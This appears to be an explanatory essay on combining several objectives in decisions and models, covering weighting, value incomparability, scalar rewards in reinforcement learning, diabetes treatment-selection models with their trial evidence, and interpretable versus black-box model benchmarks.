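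Model builders can use net benefit to train models as well as to test them. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes an interpretable points score trained to maximize the sum of net benefit at several thresholds, minus a penalty for each input. Users must still decide which thresholds to include and how much weight to give each one.

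### Where the weights come from

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the classic way of finding weights in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An interviewer asks people which trade-offs they would accept, rather than how important body weight is to them. For example, how much would a drug that didn't change your weight have to lower HbA1c for you to like it as much as B? If the patient says 10.6 mmol/mol, then losing 3 kg is worth the same to them as lowering HbA1c by 0.6 mmol/mol, or 0.2 per kilogram.

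The interviewer then checks whether the same rate applies to weight gain. Suppose the same patient would want an extra 2 mmol/mol to make up for gaining 2 kg. That rate, 1 per kilogram, is five times as high. If the score uses 0.2 for each kilogram lost and 1 for each kilogram gained, A scores 10, B scores 10.6 and D scores 11. D now ranks first because this patient dislikes gaining weight far more than they enjoy losing it, a difference that no single value of w could represent.

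Keeney and Raiffa also check whether the trade-off between two outcomes depends on a third. For example, a patient who already feels sick on a drug may care less about weight. In that case, separate scores for each outcome cannot simply be added.

People's answers about what they prefer may not be stable. Korhonen and Wallenius, cited by Ceyhan, found that people return to options they had rejected, make mistakes, and discover what they want only as they go along. Their final choice may depend on where they started. Software can also represent their preferences incorrectly. Ceyhan's system uses a language model to turn requests into formulas. When a user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, the system gave delay a weight of 0.8. The user asked again, got the same solution, and eventually had to ask for strict priority by name.

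Engineers often set the weights themselves. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers who do this are guessing at other people's preferences and at how each weight will affect the result. In one of their examples, farmers want a reservoir to store water for the summer, but people living on its shore want to avoid floods. Hayes and colleagues would have the computer find the undominated options and leave the choice to those responsible, such as a local council.

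In the same way, a doctor could show the patient A, B and D without mentioning w. This works well with three drugs, but with hundreds of options somebody has to narrow the list, and the questions they ask will reintroduce weights or thresholds.

### When neither option is better

Some people may be unable to name an exchange rate between outcomes, however carefully an interviewer questions them. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. One example is the choice between careers in accounting and skydiving.

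Chang's small-improvement argument applies to the drugs. Suppose the patient judges that neither A nor B is better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to A would make it the better drug. But if A lowered HbA1c by 12.1 mmol/mol instead of 12, the patient might still judge that neither was better, which would mean the original drugs were not equally good. A weighted sum cannot represent this judgement, because at w = 0.4 the drugs tie at 11.2 and the extra 0.1 mmol/mol breaks the tie.

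The argument does not settle whether the options can be compared at all. Chang's second argument, the chaining argument, is meant to show that they can. *Parity of Value* (2007) presents it using Mozart, Michelangelo and an imaginary, very bad composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly a greater creative genius than Talentlessi. Chang then supposes a series of composers, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Mozart. She holds that such a small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

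Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If "comparable" is vague, the chaining argument probably fails for the same reason the heap argument does. If it is precise, anyone who believes in incomparable options can say that a small step sometimes matters.

A choice may also be hard because one drug is better but the patient does not know which, or because "better" is vague, as "bald" is. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang rejects the first explanation. Chang also rejects the second, on the grounds that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by arbitrarily deciding how to use the word, but such a decision would not settle how two careers compare.

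*The Case for Comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2020) argues that whenever two things can both be ranked in some respect, one is at least as good as the other in that respect. Otherwise, it argues, some plainly valid patterns of reasoning would fail. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers a group of these arguments that rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

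The dispute is unresolved, and it affects what a patient who can't choose between two drugs should do next. If one drug is better and the patient doesn't know which, trying one of them for a month may reveal the answer. If the drugs are on a par, the patient isn't missing any fact, and a computed score that puts one drug ahead by 0.1 is falsely precise.

### Can one number hold every goal?

Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about whether a single number can represent several objectives. In this field, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually a single number it receives after each step. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They accepted that a program may have several objectives, but said that one number can represent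 weighted combinations of them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums miss some good options, such as drug D, and that a single number cannot represent strict priority. The first point counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general, because the formula with different rates for losing and gaining weight gives each drug one number, and D has the highest.

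The second point depends on how many options there are. For the four drugs, setting w at 0.01 gives the order that puts HbA1c first. But if HbA1c and weight can take any value on a continuous scale, no formula can score the options in that order. Each level of HbA1c would need a separate stretch of the number line to hold all the weights, and the line cannot contain that many separate stretches.

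Programs that make a series of decisions pose a further difficulty, because the rewards for each step must add up. Suppose the patient's two rates for weight apply to the total change over a year. Gaining a kilogram in June lowers the reward by 1 if the patient's weight had not changed before then, but by only 0.2 if they had already lost 3 kg. June's reward therefore depends on earlier months too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that rewards that depend only on the current step cannot express most tasks with several objectives. In this example, designers could avoid the problem by letting the program observe the total weight change so far.

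Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly which goals a single reward can represent. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy four standard conditions:

- completeness: for every pair of options, one is better or the person is indifferent;
- transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle;
- independence: if one option is better than another, it stays better when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option;
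- continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

A fifth condition concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. A suitable reward exists if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

Some sensible-looking rules violate the independence axiom. Suppose a clinic wants the largest average fall in HbA1c, provided that patients do not gain weight on average. Drug A lowers HbA1c by 12 mmol/mol but adds 2 kg, while drug B lowers it by 10 and takes off 3 kg, so the clinic prefers B. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each patient gets the chosen drug or B. Choosing B still lowers HbA1c by 10. Choosing A now lowers it by 11 on average and takes off 0.5 kg, so the clinic prefers A. Independence rules this reversal out, because mixing both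 options with B in the same proportion should not change which one the clinic prefers.

Defenders of a single reward can say that the clinic's rule is at fault because it lets one patient's weight loss offset another's gain. Critics can reply that real institutions have such limits and that a theory of goals should allow for them. The proof does not settle this disagreement or show that people's preferences are complete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the single-reward view means ruling out incomparable goals, and suggests staying open to other ways of describing a program's purpose.

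Even when one number could represent a goal, separate numbers for each outcome can be easier to check. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot has a single reward, its owner may learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. With separate estimates, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but made the robot 0.5 per cent more likely to bump into the dog. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the judgement that the dog's safety was worth a vase. Vamplew and colleagues add that a program with separate objectives can adapt quickly when people's priorities change.

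### What "better" can mean before anyone agrees on weights

People can often rank options without agreeing on an exact weight. If every patient in a clinic values a kilogram at 0.5 mmol/mol or more, drug B is best for all of them. Vickers and colleagues apply this idea to models. They recommend using a model if it has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold. Alarm Y would qualify if every reasonable threshold were between 10 and 30 per cent, but neither alarm would qualify if thresholds varied as much as they do for ADNEX.

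If the reasonable values of w run from 0.3 to 0.5, A is best at one end and B at the other. A cautious doctor might then choose the drug whose largest possible shortfall from the best drug is smallest. A and B could each fall short by 0.5 mmol/mol, but D never falls short by more than 0.35. D is therefore a defensible compromise even if the patient's true exchange rate is constant and D is never the best drug. Choosing D for this reason is a value judgement, because it puts avoiding a large mistake ahead of the chance of picking the best drug.

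When none of these methods ranks the options, people can still say in what respect one is better. For example, A is better at lowering HbA1c, X is better at finding illness, and a black-box model with a higher AUC than an interpretable one is better at ranking patients by risk.

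## Patient records and drug trials: choosing diabetes treatment for glucose and weight

People with type 2 diabetes usually start treatment with metformin. If their glucose stays too high, most can add any of several other drugs, and guidelines give doctors little help choosing among these drugs. Several research groups have built models that predict which drug would work best for a particular patient. The groups define "best" differently, and some consider only HbA1c.

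### Ranking five classes of drug by glucose

Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025) compared five classes of drug in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*. They used records from English general practices, in a database that covers about a fifth of the UK population. They fitted their model to 100,107 occasions on which a patient started one of the drugs, to predict HbA1c about 12 months later.

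The model ranks the drugs using nine features that most practices already record: age, sex, years since diagnosis, body mass index (BMI, which is weight relative to height), current HbA1c, two cholesterol measurements, kidney function and a liver enzyme. The method is linear regression, which predicts HbA1c as a weighted sum, with some refinements. Curved terms allow the effect of age, for example, to be steep at some ages and flat at others. Each drug class has its own curves, so a high BMI can favour one drug and count against another. A penalty on large weights, called ridge regression, makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. The computer minimises

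Σ (actual HbA1c − predicted HbA1c)² + λ × Σ (weight)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and "weight" means a number in the formula, not the patient's body weight. The objective contains no outcome except HbA1c.

For each patient, the model predicts HbA1c on each of five drug classes and ranks the class with the lowest prediction first, however small the difference. The formula also includes smoking, ethnicity, deprivation and the number of other diabetes drugs, but these shift all five predictions equally, so they cannot change the ranking.

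This model is harder to read than CURB-65 and much easier to read than Comet. Each curve has four terms, so the nine features alone have about 165 weights across the five classes. No doctor could work through them during a consultation, but anyone can plot the curves and compare them with what pharmacologists know. For example, SGLT2 inhibitors do relatively well in patients with high glucose and healthy kidneys, which makes sense because these drugs send glucose into the urine.

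| Drug class | How it lowers glucose | Average fall in HbA1c (mmol/mol) | Ranked best for women | Ranked best for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor agonists | Imitate a gut hormone that prompts insulin release | 11.2 | 72% | 9% |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | Make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine | 11.8 | 11% | 40% |
| Sulfonylureas | Make the pancreas release more insulin | 12.4 | 4% | 42% |
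| Thiazolidinediones | Make the body more sensitive to insulin | 10.7 | 13% | 8% |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | Slow the breakdown of gut hormones that prompt insulin release | 7.1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The average falls come from the records used to fit the model, and the last two columns cover all 212,166 initiations in the study. The averages alone are a poor guide to which drug is strongest, because doctors gave the drugs to different kinds of patient. Of the people starting a sulfonylurea, 79 per cent had taken only one class of diabetes drug before, compared with 12 per cent of those starting a GLP-1 drug, who had also had diabetes for three years longer on average.

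### Testing a prediction about the drug a patient did not take

Records show what happened on the drug a patient took, but not what would have happened on another. Dennis and colleagues therefore compared pairs of similar patients. Suppose the model ranks an SGLT2 inhibitor first for a 58-year-old man and his doctor prescribed one, making the prescription "concordant" with the model. The researchers would look for another man with nearly the same starting HbA1c and similar values for the other inputs, but with a "discordant" prescription, meaning a drug the model did not rank first for him. If the first man's HbA1c was 60 mmol/mol a year later and the second man's was 66, the pair would show a benefit of 6 mmol/mol.

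Dennis and colleagues tested the model on 12,373 pairs from regions they had not used to fit it. The average benefit was 5.3 mmol/mol, the same as predicted. Across 4,841 pairs from the last two years of the data, it was 5.0 mmol/mol, against a prediction of 5.2. Only 15 per cent of all initiations were of the drug the model ranked first for that patient. The model predicts that average HbA1c would have been 4.3 mmol/mol lower if every patient had started their top-ranked drug.

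Matching can only balance recorded factors. The data did not show whether patients took their medicine, for example. If doctors tended to avoid a certain drug for people who often missed doses, that drug would look better than it is.

The records also provide little information about people who could not tolerate a drug. To count towards the 12-month result, a patient had to stay on the drug and have an HbA1c test at least three months after starting it. Someone who stopped taking it after a month because of nausea would have no result, so the model learned how well each drug works in people who keep taking it.

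Randomised trials avoid the matching problem because chance decides who gets which drug. Dennis and colleagues tested the model on three trials. In one, TriMaster, each patient took three drugs in turn, so researchers could compare the same person's results on each drug. When they compared the drugs two at a time, the one the model predicted would work better lowered HbA1c by an extra 1.9 mmol/mol on average, close to the predicted 2.3. In all three trials, HbA1c fell further than the model predicted, probably because people in trials take their medicine more reliably. None of the trials included a GLP-1 drug, the model's most common recommendation for women, so the evidence for that recommendation still comes only from patient records.

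### From lower glucose to less illness

Dennis and colleagues also followed 42,977 concordant initiations and the same number of discordant ones for up to five years. They reported hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in two groups. A ratio of 0.62 means the event rate was 38 per cent lower in the concordant group.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glycaemic failure (HbA1c of 69 mmol/mol or more) | 0.62 | 0.59–0.64 |
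| Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death | 0.85 | 0.76–0.95 |
| Serious loss of kidney function | 0.71 | 0.64–0.79 |
| Damage to small blood vessels in the eyes or kidneys | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| Death from any cause | 0.95 | 0.83–1.09 |

The first row shows that the glucose benefit lasts. After five years, 35 per cent of the concordant group had reached glycaemic failure, compared with 46 per cent of the discordant group. The result for deaths is inconclusive because its interval ranges from a 17 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. The researchers stopped following patients who changed treatment, so follow-up averaged less than two years. They note that glucose control may take longer than five years to affect mortality.

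The lower risks of heart and kidney disease may have little to do with choosing the right drug for glucose. GLP-1 drugs and SGLT2 inhibitors also protect the heart and kidneys in ways other than lowering glucose, and the model ranked one of these classes first for 62 per cent of initiations. Dennis and colleagues think this explains most of the benefit. A model that ignored glucose and favoured those two classes might have done as well on these outcomes. Among people with no history of cardiovascular disease, the researchers found no evidence that following the model reduced heart attacks, strokes and heart failure.

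### If weight and hypoglycaemia counted

The model ranked a sulfonylurea first for 42.2 per cent of men's initiations, more than any other class. Sulfonylureas tend to increase weight. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports weight gains of 1.7 kg on the sulfonylurea glibenclamide and 2.6 kg on another, chlorpropamide, in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, a long trial in people with newly diagnosed diabetes. Sulfonylureas can also cause hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, because they make the pancreas release insulin even when glucose is not high. Mild hypoglycaemia makes people shaky and confused, and severe hypoglycaemia can make them lose consciousness.

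A rough calculation shows how much a drug's effect on weight could matter to the choice of treatment. The SGLT2 inhibitor in TriMaster reduced weight by about 2 kg, so a patient might weigh 3.7 kg less on it than on glibenclamide. Suppose the model predicts that a sulfonylurea would lower a man's HbA1c by 1 mmol/mol more than an SGLT2 inhibitor. On a weighted sum of the two outcomes, the sulfonylurea would be the better choice only if he valued losing a kilogram less than lowering his HbA1c by 0.27 mmol/mol. If the sulfonylurea's advantage were 3 mmol/mol, that threshold would be 0.81 mmol/mol. The true figures may differ, because these weight changes come from different trials and the sulfonylurea in Dennis and colleagues' data was gliclazide rather than glibenclamide.

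Dennis and colleagues treat 3 mmol/mol as the smallest difference that matters clinically, and the top-ranked drug led all the others by that much in only 24 per cent of initiations. In the remaining cases, a patient could take the second-ranked drug for the sake of weight or side effects and lose little glucose control. The number of men who would switch from a sulfonylurea depends on which drug ranked second for each of them.

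Adding cost to the objective could move sulfonylureas, which are off patent, back up the ranking. Dennis and colleagues want doctors to consider the predictions alongside side effects, cost, availability and the protection that some drugs give the heart and kidneys. They also suggest extending the method to weight and side effects.

An earlier model from the same group shows how the outcomes can conflict. Cardoso, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists*, used a large set of decision trees to predict which of these two classes would lower a patient's HbA1c more. In the records of the 7,293 people for whom the model predicted that a GLP-1 drug would be better by more than 5 mmol/mol, HbA1c fell by 15.7 mmol/mol on GLP-1 drugs and 9.0 on SGLT2 inhibitors. But patients in this group, and in every other, lost more weight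 on SGLT2 inhibitors. Patients on SGLT2 inhibitors also had lower rates of new heart failure and kidney disease, with no clear sign that this depended on which drug was better for glucose.

Some outcomes did favour the same drug as glucose. Patients were less likely to stop taking a drug within six months if the model had favoured it, which suggests that they tolerated it better. Güdemann, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitor therapies*, found similarly mixed results for another pair of drugs. For one group of patients, the model predicted that a DPP-4 inhibitor would lower HbA1c by over 3 mmol/mol more than an SGLT2 inhibitor would. SGLT2 inhibitors hardly lowered HbA1c in this group, and patients stopped taking them more often, but patients still lost more weight on SGLT2 inhibitors than on DPP-4 inhibitors.

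Cardoso and colleagues' result on weight contradicts randomised trials, in which most GLP-1 drugs reduce weight more than SGLT2 inhibitors do. They suggest that patients in ordinary practice take GLP-1 drugs less reliably. If so, both results could be right, because the trials estimate what a drug does when people take it, while the records show what tends to happen after a doctor prescribes it. For a patient who is sure to take every dose, the trials are probably a better guide.

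Newer drugs can remove the conflict between glucose and weight. The models of Dennis and Cardoso do not cover semaglutide, a powerful GLP-1 drug, or tirzepatide, which imitates two gut hormones. The SURPASS-2 trial compared three doses of tirzepatide with 1 mg of semaglutide in 1,879 people, and every dose of tirzepatide lowered both HbA1c and weight more. *Tirzepatide Versus Semaglutide on Weight Loss in Type 2 Diabetes Patients* reports weight losses of 8.2, 9.8 and 11.9 per cent on tirzepatide and 6.1 per cent on semaglutide. Tirzepatide dominates semaglutide on these two outcomes, but price, side effects or longer experience with semaglutide could still change a patient's choice.

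### A neural network with two targets

Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, included weight in the objective from the start. Their model is a neural network with 5,219 adjustable parameters. They first trained it on artificial cases to reproduce treatment guidelines by choosing among 38 drug combinations. They then retrained it on 597 courses of treatment from a specialist diabetes clinic and tested it on another 256.

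The network predicts whether a treatment will meet two conditions for success. If HbA1c starts at 6.5 per cent or more, it must fall by at least 0.3 percentage points, or about 3 mmol/mol. If the patient's BMI is 28 or more, they must not gain weight. Four invented patients illustrate what these thresholds leave out.

| Invented patient | BMI at start | HbA1c before and after | Change in weight | Result |
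|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 31 | 10.0% → 7.0% | +0.2 kg | Failure |
| Ben | 31 | 7.0% → 6.7% | None | Success |
| Carla | 27 | 8.0% → 7.6% | +6 kg | Success |
| David | 36 | 7.4% → 7.2% | −12 kg | Failure |

Anna's HbA1c fell ten times as far as Ben's, but under the rule her treatment counts as a failure because of a weight gain that could have come from drinking a glass of water. Carla gained 6 kg, but this doesn't count against her treatment because her BMI was below 28. Few doctors would rank these four results this way.

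To evaluate the network, Lozhkina and colleagues looked at the test cases in which the doctor happened to prescribe what the network recommended. One version of the network also used data from continuous glucose monitors, which measure glucose every few minutes.

| Treatments in the test set | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 131 of 256 | 51.2% |
| Followed the guidelines | 20 of 37 | 54% |
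| Matched the network's advice, without sensor data | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| Matched the network's advice, with sensor data | 22 of 34 | 65% |

The percentages rise steadily, but the last three rows contain fewer than 40 treatments each. Lozhkina and colleagues compared the guidelines with the sensor version and obtained a P value of .48, which means that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. If the two groups are treated as independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the guidelines to 33 in favour of the sensor version. Only 32 of the 256 test cases had any sensor data, so there is little evidence that the sensors helped.

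The combined score also doesn't show that the network's improvement, if it is real, came only from weight. Of the 34 treatments that matched the network's advice, 28 met the weight condition, compared with 26 of the 37 that followed the guidelines. For HbA1c, the figures were 24 of 34 and 27 of 37, which is slightly worse for the network.

The test may also have favoured the network because Lozhkina and colleagues divided the data by course of treatment instead of by patient. The 853 courses came from only 533 people, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data, and the network may have learned something about individuals that would not help with new patients. The researchers chose this split because dividing so few patients would have left the two sets with different mixtures of illness.

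The patients whose treatment matched the network's advice started with a higher HbA1c than the others (8.5 per cent compared with 7.6 per cent). Lozhkina and colleagues take this as evidence that these patients were not easier to treat, but a fall of 0.3 points is usually easier to achieve from a higher starting point.

The researchers are affiliated with the University of Bern and Metadvice, a Swiss company, so a test by an independent group would be valuable. They conclude that their findings do not establish a clinical benefit and call for randomised studies.

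### What doctors noticed about the advice

Lozhkina and colleagues also asked 12 general practitioners and 12 diabetes specialists to compare the network's advice with the guidelines for 18 patients for whom the two differed. The doctors often found the network's suggestions reasonable but did not routinely accept them.

For six patients on metformin, insulin and a GLP-1 drug, the network recommended replacing the GLP-1 drug with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The general practitioners were sceptical because of the cost and possible side effects, and the specialists generally agreed. Cost and side effects are outcomes that the definition of success leaves out.

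For seven other patients, the network recommended replacing insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The doctors liked the idea but wanted to reduce the insulin gradually, and some wondered whether the dose was too high to stop. The network did not use drug doses as an input. For some of these patients, specialists suggested weight-loss surgery, which was not among the network's 38 options.

For the last five patients, the network recommended withdrawing insulin. General practitioners thought this suitable only in palliative care, and specialists considered the patients' HbA1c too high. Here the doctors disagreed with the network's recommendation over an outcome that was part of its objective.

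Doctors could raise the question of cost without understanding the network, because they already knew about the drugs. The network would have been hard to understand anyway. Lozhkina and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind its advice using Shapley values, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and found none. Their evaluation recorded only opinions, so it cannot show whether acting on the doctors' objections would have led to better results for patients.

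A tool could also avoid pass marks by reporting each outcome separately. Buse, Holst and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype of an evidence-based tool to aid individualized treatment*, used randomised trial data to predict changes in HbA1c and weight as two numbers. Someone like Anna would see a large fall in HbA1c and a tiny weight gain, and could decide how much each mattered to her. The prototype did not yet account for patients' other illnesses, and Buse and colleagues also wanted to add outcomes that matter more directly to patients.

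Richard Pratley, one of the tool's developers, described other problems in Healio's *Precision medicine app can help improve individualized treatment, diabetes outcomes* (2022). The tool could not compare treatments directly, and results from trial participants may not apply to everyone else. He also thought nobody would use a tool developed by a single company.

### Patients who tried three drugs

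A patient who has taken several drugs can compare them on outcomes that no researcher thought to measure. The TriMaster trial randomised 525 people in the UK to take three drugs in different orders, for 16 weeks each (Shields, Dennis and colleagues, 2022, *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*). Neither the patients nor the researchers knew which drug a patient was taking. A companion paper, *Patient preference for second and third line therapies in type 2 diabetes* (Shields, Angwin and colleagues, 2022), reported which drug people preferred after trying all three.

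| | Pioglitazone (a thiazolidinedione) | Sitagliptin (a DPP-4 inhibitor) | Canagliflozin (an SGLT2 inhibitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average HbA1c (mmol/mol) | 59.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| Average weight (kg) | 94.9 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| Average number of new side effects | 1.59 | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| Patients whose HbA1c was lowest on this drug | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| Patients who preferred this drug | 25% | 35% | 38% |

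The drugs had almost the same average effect on HbA1c, but each worked better for different patients. Patients with a BMI over 30 had an HbA1c 1.4 mmol/mol lower on pioglitazone than on sitagliptin, while patients with a lower BMI did better on sitagliptin by 1.5 mmol/mol. Kidney function similarly predicted whether sitagliptin or canagliflozin would work better. These rules are simple enough for a doctor to remember, and Shields and colleagues estimate that following them instead of doing the opposite would improve HbA1c by about 3 mmol/mol.

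The BMI rule was much less useful for predicting which drug patients preferred. Among heavier patients, 49 per cent preferred pioglitazone to sitagliptin, compared with 43 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that pioglitazone also increased weight, and did so more in heavier patients. The exact weight differences are uncertain because each drug's effect on weight carried over into the period when patients took the next.

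Patients ranked the drugs twice, before and after learning their HbA1c and weight on each one. The share who preferred the drug that had given them their lowest HbA1c rose from 53 per cent before they saw the results to 70 per cent afterwards. About a quarter of patients changed their first choice, and most of those gave HbA1c as a reason. They may have wanted a low HbA1c all along, or they may have chosen it because doctors had taught them to care about it. The final rankings are therefore not independent evidence that HbA1c is the right target.

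Weight mattered less than patients had expected. Before the trial, 86 per cent rated it as important or very important, but only 45 per cent ended up choosing the drug on which they weighed least, compared with 67 per cent who chose the one with the fewest side effects. Shields and colleagues suggest that the weight changes may have been too small to matter much. In earlier surveys, people mainly gave up glucose control for weight losses of more than 3 kg. An objective based on patients' answers before treatment might therefore have given weight too much importance.

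TriMaster also shows the limits of the five-drug model's rankings. The model ranked a DPP-4 inhibitor first for only 12 of 212,166 initiations, but 35 per cent of TriMaster's patients preferred one, and 37 per cent had their lowest HbA1c on it. These figures do not prove the model wrong, because the trial offered fewer alternatives and a single HbA1c reading varies by chance. But the model predicts an average for people with the same recorded features, so a drug that is never best on average may still be best for many individuals, and nobody can identify them until they have tried it.

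Shields and colleagues propose that patients try several drugs when a model's predictions show no clear best choice. Patients could then weigh every effect they notice, including effects missing from any model's objective. Trying the drugs would not reveal benefits and harms that take years to appear, or rare harms such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers have not yet tested whether patients who choose this way do better in the long run.

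### Lower glucose and more deaths

The ACCORD trial followed people long enough to show that better glucose control can come with worse outcomes. It randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of cardiovascular disease to intensive or standard treatment. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6 per cent in the intensive group, often by combining several drugs, and 7.0 to 7.9 per cent in the standard group.

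| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c achieved | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 patients | 371 patients |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| Average weight gain | 3.5 kg | 0.4 kg |

Intensive treatment was clearly better if judged by HbA1c alone, with a difference of 1.1 percentage points. That is about 12 mmol/mol, more than twice the average benefit of following the five-drug model. But the death rate was 22 per cent higher in the intensive group (confidence interval 1 to 46 per cent), and the researchers ended the intensive treatment early. The small difference in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths could have been due to chance.

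Adding weight and hypoglycaemia to the objective would have made intensive treatment look worse, but perhaps for the wrong reason. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* describes weight gain as a plausible cause of the extra deaths, but Diabetes on the Net's *ACCORD study design* reports that later analyses ruled out weight gain, severe hypoglycaemia and particular drugs as explanations. A model could therefore predict glucose, weight and hypoglycaemia perfectly and still fail to predict the deaths.

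Including deaths in the objective may not be enough either, if the rule for combining outcomes gives them little influence. *Intensive glycemic control and kidney disease risk* reanalysed 9,848 ACCORD patients by ranking outcomes from death down to milder signs of kidney damage. The method pairs patients from the two treatment groups and compares them on the most serious outcome first, moving to milder ones only when there is no difference. On the broadest version of this ranking, the two treatments tied, with odds of a better result of 1.00. Only 622 patients died, so in nearly nine out of ten pairs both patients would have survived, and milder outcomes would have decided the comparison.

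ACCORD does not show that a low HbA1c is always dangerous. Patients given intensive treatment in another large trial, ADVANCE, also reached a median of 6.4 per cent. The review *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that deaths in ADVANCE were 7 per cent lower with intensive treatment than with standard treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. *Estimation of individual beneficial and adverse effects of intensive glucose control* found no evidence of extra deaths in that trial, even among the patients at highest risk of dying. ADVANCE had different patients, and they approached the target gradually over three years. An objective based only on final HbA1c would score the intensive treatments in the two trials the same.

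## Benchmark comparisons: how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

The philosophical case for black-box models depends on their predicting more accurately than interpretable models. Researchers test this by training both kinds of model on the same records and comparing their scores on unseen cases. On tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure, the best interpretable models usually come within a few percentage points of the best black boxes. Black boxes have a clear lead on images, text and open-ended problems.

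### From Breiman to Rudin

In his 2001 paper "Two Cultures", the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He complained that statisticians fitted simple formulas to complicated data and rarely checked how well the formulas predicted. He gave decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own invention, the random forest, combines many trees and predicts better than one tree, but nobody can follow all the trees at once.

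Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disagreed. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand later found that simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a large public collection of datasets.

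In a 2019 paper against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A single counterexample can refute the claim that the trade-off is necessary, but it is little evidence of how often people face one in practice.

One of Rudin's counterexamples is a short rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, this rule made each kind of error about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries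 will contain at least one.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best model a computer could find. Rudin's example from credit scoring is more convincing. Entrants in a 2018 competition had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize from FICO.

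Rudin also worked on predicting fires and explosions under New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and the engineers' comments helped the team find faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly. Most benchmarks use a fixed dataset, so they don't measure this advantage of interpretable models.

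### Why a simple model may be good enough

Rudin's main theoretical argument is that many datasets allow very different models to predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

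F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model misclassifies 20 per cent of patients and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model in F that misclassifies at most 21 per cent of them.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set must include a simple model. Suppose the candidate models are curves relating age to risk, and a good but wiggly curve has smoother curves close to it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include every curve close to the wiggly one, it includes those smoother curves too. But if no simple model makes nearly the same predictions as the complicated one, even a large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model.

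Researchers can rarely list every model in F, but they can run several standard methods, such as random forests and neural networks. If these methods score about the same on a dataset, the Rashomon set may well be large. Semenova and colleagues recommend running them first, because searching for an accurate interpretable model takes more computation.

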